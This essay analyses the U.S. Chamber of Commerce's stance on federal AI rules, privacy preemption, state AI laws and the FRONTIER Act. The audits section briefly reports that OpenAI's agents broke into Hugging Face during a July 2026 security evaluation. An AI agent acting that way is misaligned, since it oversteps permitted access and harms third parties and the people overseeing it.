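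The Chamber also did not sign an October 2024 letter in which dozens of companies and organisations urged congressional leaders to authorize the Institute and fund its work, including pre-release testing. Signatories of the letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), included TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association, the National Retail Federation, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. IBM and Salesforce, which had each had an employee on the Chamber's AI Commission, also signed. The Chamber was also missing from a similar letter in July.

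Given these omissions, authorizing the Institute was probably not a priority for the Chamber. They do not show whether it had objections, and it appears never to have publicly opposed the bills. Neither bill became law, and the Trump administration renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

### Reviewing existing law first

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's main argument against new AI rules, made in its July 2024 statement, was that Congress should finish reviewing the current laws that affect AI safety "before passing AI-specific legislation". A week later, it told the Senate Commerce Committee that the roadmap supported the same approach. This is only partly right, because the senators did not ask committees to finish such a review before working on testing or liability.

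The Chamber made an exception when it supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act without waiting for a full review. It argued that the need was urgent and that authorities lacked the power to act, and its AI Commission had already identified the problem. This suggests the Chamber will accept a new AI law when the gap in existing law is obvious and the new law addresses a specific abuse.

In the same letter, the Chamber asked Congress and the administration to consider *Loper Bright*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Chamber did not want agencies to regulate AI under ambiguous powers. But this makes it harder to rely on existing law, because if an agency cannot extend an old statute to cover a new AI problem, Congress has to pass a new one or leave the problem unaddressed.

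By October 2025 the Chamber had also become warier of some voluntary measures. It asked the White House to end the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments, under which companies had promised to test their models before release, because it was unclear whether the commitments still applied. It also wanted changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, partly because state lawmakers increasingly cited the voluntary guide as a baseline for regulation. In February 2024 the Chamber had called the framework an essential step. It continued to ask for a review of existing law and said any new rules should address "specific, tangible harms".

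### Audits and incident reporting in 2026

Supporters of binding rules reply that waiting for tangible harm is poor policy when the harm could be very large. Their best example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Public Citizen (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the agents' objectives and controlled the safeguards, and argued that the public and other businesses should not bear the risks of such work.

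The example is awkward for the Chamber. Rules focused on intended use might not cover a model that causes damage before anyone uses it commercially. The Chamber's argument for sharing responsibility along the supply chain is also weaker when the developer is running the system itself.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The Chamber's concern about low-risk software does not address that argument, since the groups wanted rules for advanced AI. Its concern about rigid rules is more relevant, because tests written into law could soon be out of date. The roadmap proposed to deal with this by updating the rules as research advanced.

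The two sides are closer on incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends it alongside checks before release, and cites unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Tomkowitz supported transparency about AI incidents as long as companies had time to verify the facts and judge how serious the incidents were, but the Chamber did not suggest a deadline.

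At the federal level, the Chamber has said much less. In its March 2026 statement on the White House's AI framework, it praised the idea of a single national policy but did not mention audits. In June, Durbin did not mention audits or incident reporting for frontier developers (the companies building the most advanced models). In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require both audits and incident reporting, according to Obernolte's office.

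TechNet commented on the FRONTIER Act and called the June draft that preceded it "a constructive starting point", while BSA (2026), a software trade association, described that draft as credible and substantive. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside reviews. The Chamber appears to have made no public statement on the bill. It complained that New York's proposals would burden ordinary software, but that objection would be hard to make against the FRONTIER Act, which concentrates on the largest developers.

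## How did the Chamber respond to the House Task Force report, and what did it seek on state laws?

The Chamber responded to the Task Force report on the day it came out, 17 December 2024, with a five-sentence statement by Jordan Crenshaw, C_TEC's senior vice president. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) applauded the report and thanked Obernolte and Lieu for their leadership. Crenshaw raised no objections, whereas Richards had made two complaints about the roadmap, which was an eighth as long.

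Crenshaw wrote that the findings and recommendations in the Task Force's report "closely align" with the Chamber's call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach, and that the Task Force rightly acknowledged AI's benefits, including those for small businesses. Crenshaw also looked forward to working with the members on their recommendations, "including the implementation of a preemptive national privacy law". The report supports the claims about regulation and small businesses, but it does not recommend a preemptive privacy law.

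### The claims against the report

Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quote a count of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in the report's 15 chapters, although some accounts give 85 recommendations. They also collected fifteen reactions, in which supporters and critics of the report agreed that it was sector-specific. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, praised the Task Force for relying on each industry's regulators. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, criticised the same "ex-post, sector-based approach" and thought it would leave preventable harms in place because it did not require safety measures during product development.

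The report also takes a risk-based approach, though that term covers a wide range of policies. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy quoted the Task Force's view that "a thoughtful, risk-based approach to AI governance can promote innovation" as support for robust safety measures, while Crenshaw took the same approach as support for the Chamber's position. Green-Lowe also pointed to a passage in which the Task Force accepted that some AI risks are new and that Congress needs to examine how well existing rules address them. That is close to the AI Commission's principle that new law should fill gaps in existing law.

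The Chamber's claim about small businesses is accurate but selective. The Task Force devoted a chapter to them and described how AI could help them, but it also found that many lack the money and other resources to adopt AI, and that they have particular trouble complying with regulation. The finding about regulation would have supported the Chamber's usual argument against state laws, which is based on the cost of compliance for small businesses.

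The Task Force found that AI could make privacy harms worse, that Americans have limited recourse for many of them, and that federal privacy law could add to state law. It recommended that Congress explore ways to provide access to data while protecting privacy, and keep privacy laws general and technology-neutral. Neither recommendation includes passing a comprehensive privacy law, let alone one that overrides state laws.

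The Task Force discussed preemption in a separate chapter. It called preemption a tool Congress could use for various purposes, explained that a federal law can set a minimum or a maximum for the states, and warned of complex legal and policy questions. In that chapter, it recommended only a study of the federal and state rules that apply to AI in different sectors. Castro thought the discussion highlighted the benefits of a single national framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to stop the growth of state AI laws and complained that the report "completely punts" on preemption. His criticism is good evidence against Crenshaw's wording, because he would have welcomed a recommendation to preempt.

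A more generous reading is that Crenshaw was listing a subject for future work with the members rather than describing their recommendations, but the sentence is hard to read that way. Crenshaw also left out the proposed study, although it resembled the inventory of existing law that the Chamber had requested in 2023 and would have covered state law too.

Crenshaw's statement does not mention civil rights, which the Task Force covered in another chapter. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, listed that chapter's main proposals as human oversight, action against discriminatory AI, stronger regulators, more transparency and technical standards. Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the Task Force's recognition that AI was already harming people through discrimination and surveillance, but wanted more concrete action. Crenshaw's statement is little more than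 100 words long, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Chamber disagreed with the civil rights proposals. But because of the omission, the Chamber's praise for the report isn't evidence that it supported them either.

### One national privacy standard

The Chamber had been asking for a preemptive federal privacy law for years, which probably explains why Crenshaw mentioned one. Its two main conditions were that the law replace state privacy laws and that only government agencies enforce it.

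The leading bill of 2024, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), met neither condition. In a letter to a Senate subcommittee on 9 May 2024, six days before the roadmap appeared, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called APRA "deeply flawed and unworkable" in its current form.

Much of the dispute over preemption was about whether a federal law should override only state laws "covered by" its provisions, as APRA would have done, or all state laws "related to" data privacy and security, as the Chamber wanted. The Supreme Court reads wording like "covered by" narrowly, so a federal rule displaces a state law only if it substantially takes over the same subject. For example, if a federal act regulated the sale of personal data but had no rules on face scans in shops, a state law on face scans would probably survive under "covered by" but would probably be overridden under "related to," even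 though no federal rule would replace it.

APRA also made exceptions for state laws on consumer protection and health data, and for some remedies under California's privacy act and Illinois's law on biometric data. The Chamber expected lawyers and state legislatures to use these exceptions to get around the federal law. In its statement of 11 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended following the Airline Deregulation Act, which overrides state law across a broad category of activity. The Chamber also noted that Obernolte and another House Republican, Buddy Carter, had proposed similar language as an amendment to APRA. Crenshaw's reference to a preemptive law therefore fits the record of Obernolte, the Task Force chairman, better than it fits the report, which members of both parties had to agree on.

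The Senate roadmap had also called for a comprehensive federal privacy law covering subjects such as data security, consent and data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information), but it did not mention preemption. Richards did not mention the proposal in the Chamber's response, possibly because the Chamber had just opposed APRA and praising a privacy law without preemption could have looked like support for that bill. Miller (2024) reported in *Transcript* that APRA appeared to have collapsed by July.

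In its July statement, the Chamber also urged Congress to pass a privacy law before any AI-specific laws, while reviewing existing law, arguing that AI needs public trust. Passing the privacy law first would also have let the Chamber obtain preemption on data, which most AI systems depend on, before Congress decided whether to regulate AI.

### Private lawsuits

The Chamber wants the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to enforce privacy law. It opposes a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations. In its May 2024 letter, it argued that district courts would interpret the law inconsistently, that the threat of large class actions would push companies into expensive settlements, and that lawyers would gain more from the settlements than consumers would. It also argued that agencies understand the technology better and can give businesses consistent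 guidance.

The Chamber later cited lawsuits under state wiretap laws, which legislators wrote to stop telephone eavesdropping. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, reported more than 4,000 lawsuits using these laws against ordinary web tools such as cookies, including more than 2,000 against retailers, healthcare facilities and financial firms. The figures support the claim that lawyers can apply an old right to sue to practices legislators did not expect, but they do not show how many of the cases lacked merit.

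The main argument for private lawsuits is that agencies have limited staff and cannot pursue every violation. Government fines also do nothing for people whose information a company misused, unless the agency obtains compensation for them. The Chamber's preferred system depends heavily on well-funded regulators, but in arguing against lawsuits, the Chamber does not address what happens when regulators lack the money or the will to act.

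The Chamber claimed in July 2024 that all nineteen states with privacy laws had rejected private lawsuits. That is slightly too broad, since California lets people sue over some data breaches.

### The bill the Chamber supported

In April 2025 comments to a House privacy working group, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) recommended basing a federal privacy law on the "Consensus Privacy Approach", its name for similar laws in sixteen states, including Texas, Virginia and Kentucky. These laws let people see, correct and delete data that companies hold about them, and opt out of some uses. Nearly 40 other trade associations had joined the Chamber in asking Congress to draw on the state laws.

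In June 2026 the Chamber found a bill it could support, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413). The table compares the Chamber's descriptions of that bill and the 2024 draft of APRA.

| | APRA | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| State privacy laws | Overrides those "covered by" the act, with exceptions | Overrides those "related to" its subject |
| Enforcement | Includes private lawsuits | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general only |
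| Limits on data collection | What is necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service | Similar to the state laws that require data to be "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for a disclosed purpose |
| Automated decisions | Rights to opt out, which the Chamber thought would encourage lawsuits | Right to opt out of automated profiling in areas such as lending, employment and housing |
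| Chamber's position | Opposed | Supported |

The SECURE Data Act would let all Americans opt out of targeted advertising, require consent before companies process the data of children under sixteen, and create a national registry of data brokers. Not every state offers these protections, so the act would give some people more protection than they have now.

Crenshaw went further and wrote that the federal bill "mirrors, not diminishes" state protections. But his statement includes a counterexample, Maryland, which allows companies to collect only the data they need for a product or service the customer requested. Crenshaw contrasted this rule with the looser standard in most other states. If the bill replaced Maryland's law with that standard, people in Maryland would lose protection.

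The Chamber's estimate of the cost of separate state laws is also a poor measure of what businesses pay now. It cited a 2022 ITIF report that put the cost of a patchwork at $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. ITIF modelled a future in which all 50 states had their own laws and added up the costs over ten years. By the Chamber's own count, 20 states had adopted the consensus approach by June 2026, and it had described that approach as a common framework. Complying with several state laws should cost less when they are similar, though the remaining differences still matter, especially to a small firm without a lawyer.

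### The case for state laws

In response to the Task Force report, Venzke argued that Congress should avoid unnecessarily cutting off state authority, because states can try out protections before Congress agrees on any, and their mistakes affect fewer people. Venzke wanted federal law to be "a floor upon which states can build protections", since broad preemption would make policy harder to change and leave some harms without a remedy. Fazlullah also asked Congress to set a strong minimum standard and support state efforts.

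The Chamber's record on privacy supports part of this argument. It backed privacy bills in Texas, Virginia and Tennessee while Congress failed to pass one, and then offered the results as a national model. Without state laws, there would have been no consensus approach to copy. The Chamber can reply that experiments should end once a good rule emerges, and that a company selling in every state should not have to follow the strictest state's rules. This is a reasonable argument for a national privacy standard, but it is harder to apply to AI, where states had much less experience and Congress had no comparable model to adopt.

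Thierer thought it was more dangerous to let the states continue regulating AI. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024, Connecticut had nearly done so, and lawmakers in Texas were considering one. He feared that such laws would bring European-style regulation to the United States and make the Task Force's other recommendations irrelevant.

### From privacy laws to AI laws

By mid-2025 the Chamber was asking Congress to restrain state AI laws too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into a budget bill, and Richards defended it on 6 June. Richards wrote that states and localities had introduced more than a thousand AI-related bills that year, creating a fragmented landscape that hurt small businesses. That number overstates the burden on businesses, because most bills never become law.

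The privacy law that the Chamber wanted, the SECURE Data Act, would replace state rules with federal ones, while the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their rules before Congress had written any. Richards argued that the pause would give Congress time to develop a national framework. But it would also have removed pressure on Congress to act and, in the meantime, reopened any gaps that states had filled, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Commission's gap-filling rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

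President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which also argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised Trump for addressing the patchwork of state laws, but called it "essential" that Congress make a national policy permanent. This was realistic, since a president cannot repeal state laws and a successor could withdraw the order.

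In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, welcomed it as a way to prevent "a 50-state patchwork" and promised to work with both parties in Congress, according to the Chamber. On 30 June, Durbin told a House subcommittee that fragmented AI and privacy rules could raise compliance and litigation costs for small businesses, TechInformed reported. Earlier in June, Crenshaw had cited a Chamber survey in which 65% of small businesses feared such costs from other states' laws. The survey measured concern, not spending, but it suggests that the Chamber's worry was not confined to large technology companies.

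The Chamber made a similar argument about cities. In October 2026 testimony on the New York City Council's AI bills, Tomkowitz warned that local rules could conflict with those of other governments and discourage investment. Tomkowitz also asked the council to consider whether its bills were necessary now that New York State had enacted the RAISE Act, which sets safety and transparency rules for developers of advanced AI. This argument shows that the Chamber will work with state rules in practice while asking Congress for a national standard, though it does not amount to an endorsement of the RAISE Act.

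Tomkowitz objected to the content of the bills as well as their number. Broad definitions of terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" could cover routine software, and several bills would make businesses comply with standards that did not yet exist. These problems would remain if Congress passed the same bills, so the Chamber opposes state and local laws partly because of what they require.

### The FRONTIER Act

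Obernolte's Task Force had recommended only a study on preemption. Eighteen months later, in June 2026, he and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from passing laws aimed at model development, such as a requirement to test models before release, but would still have let them regulate how people use AI. A state could therefore have kept its rules on AI in hiring or lending. The draft would have helped AI developers more than the small businesses in the Chamber's arguments, most of which use AI tools that other companies built.

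Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, drawing it from the broader draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill's duties, which vary with a developer's size, include audits, incident reporting and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte described the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

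The July bill was narrower than the June draft, but its preemption had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that this would permanently limit what states could do. It also objected that developers would make the initial decision to release a dangerous model, although it credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* objected more broadly that Obernolte and Trahan's plans would take powers from the states without offering strong federal protections in return.

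The length of preemption matters because AI changes quickly. A three-year limit would press Congress to revisit the subject, and states could act again if it did not. Permanent preemption would give companies more certainty, but only Congress could fix the federal rules if they became outdated. In December 2025, the Chamber asked for a permanent national policy, which suggests that it would prefer permanent preemption.

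In November 2026 the FRONTIER Act moved to floor preemption, which would let states keep stricter laws. The change addresses much of the objection that the bill would restrict states too much. It also weakens the uniform standard the bill was meant to create, since a developer could again face different duties in California and New York. The Chamber had opposed APRA in 2024 partly because it would "empower states to regulate beyond federal standards", and the same objection would apply here. But the Chamber appears to have said nothing publicly about the bill, before or after the change.
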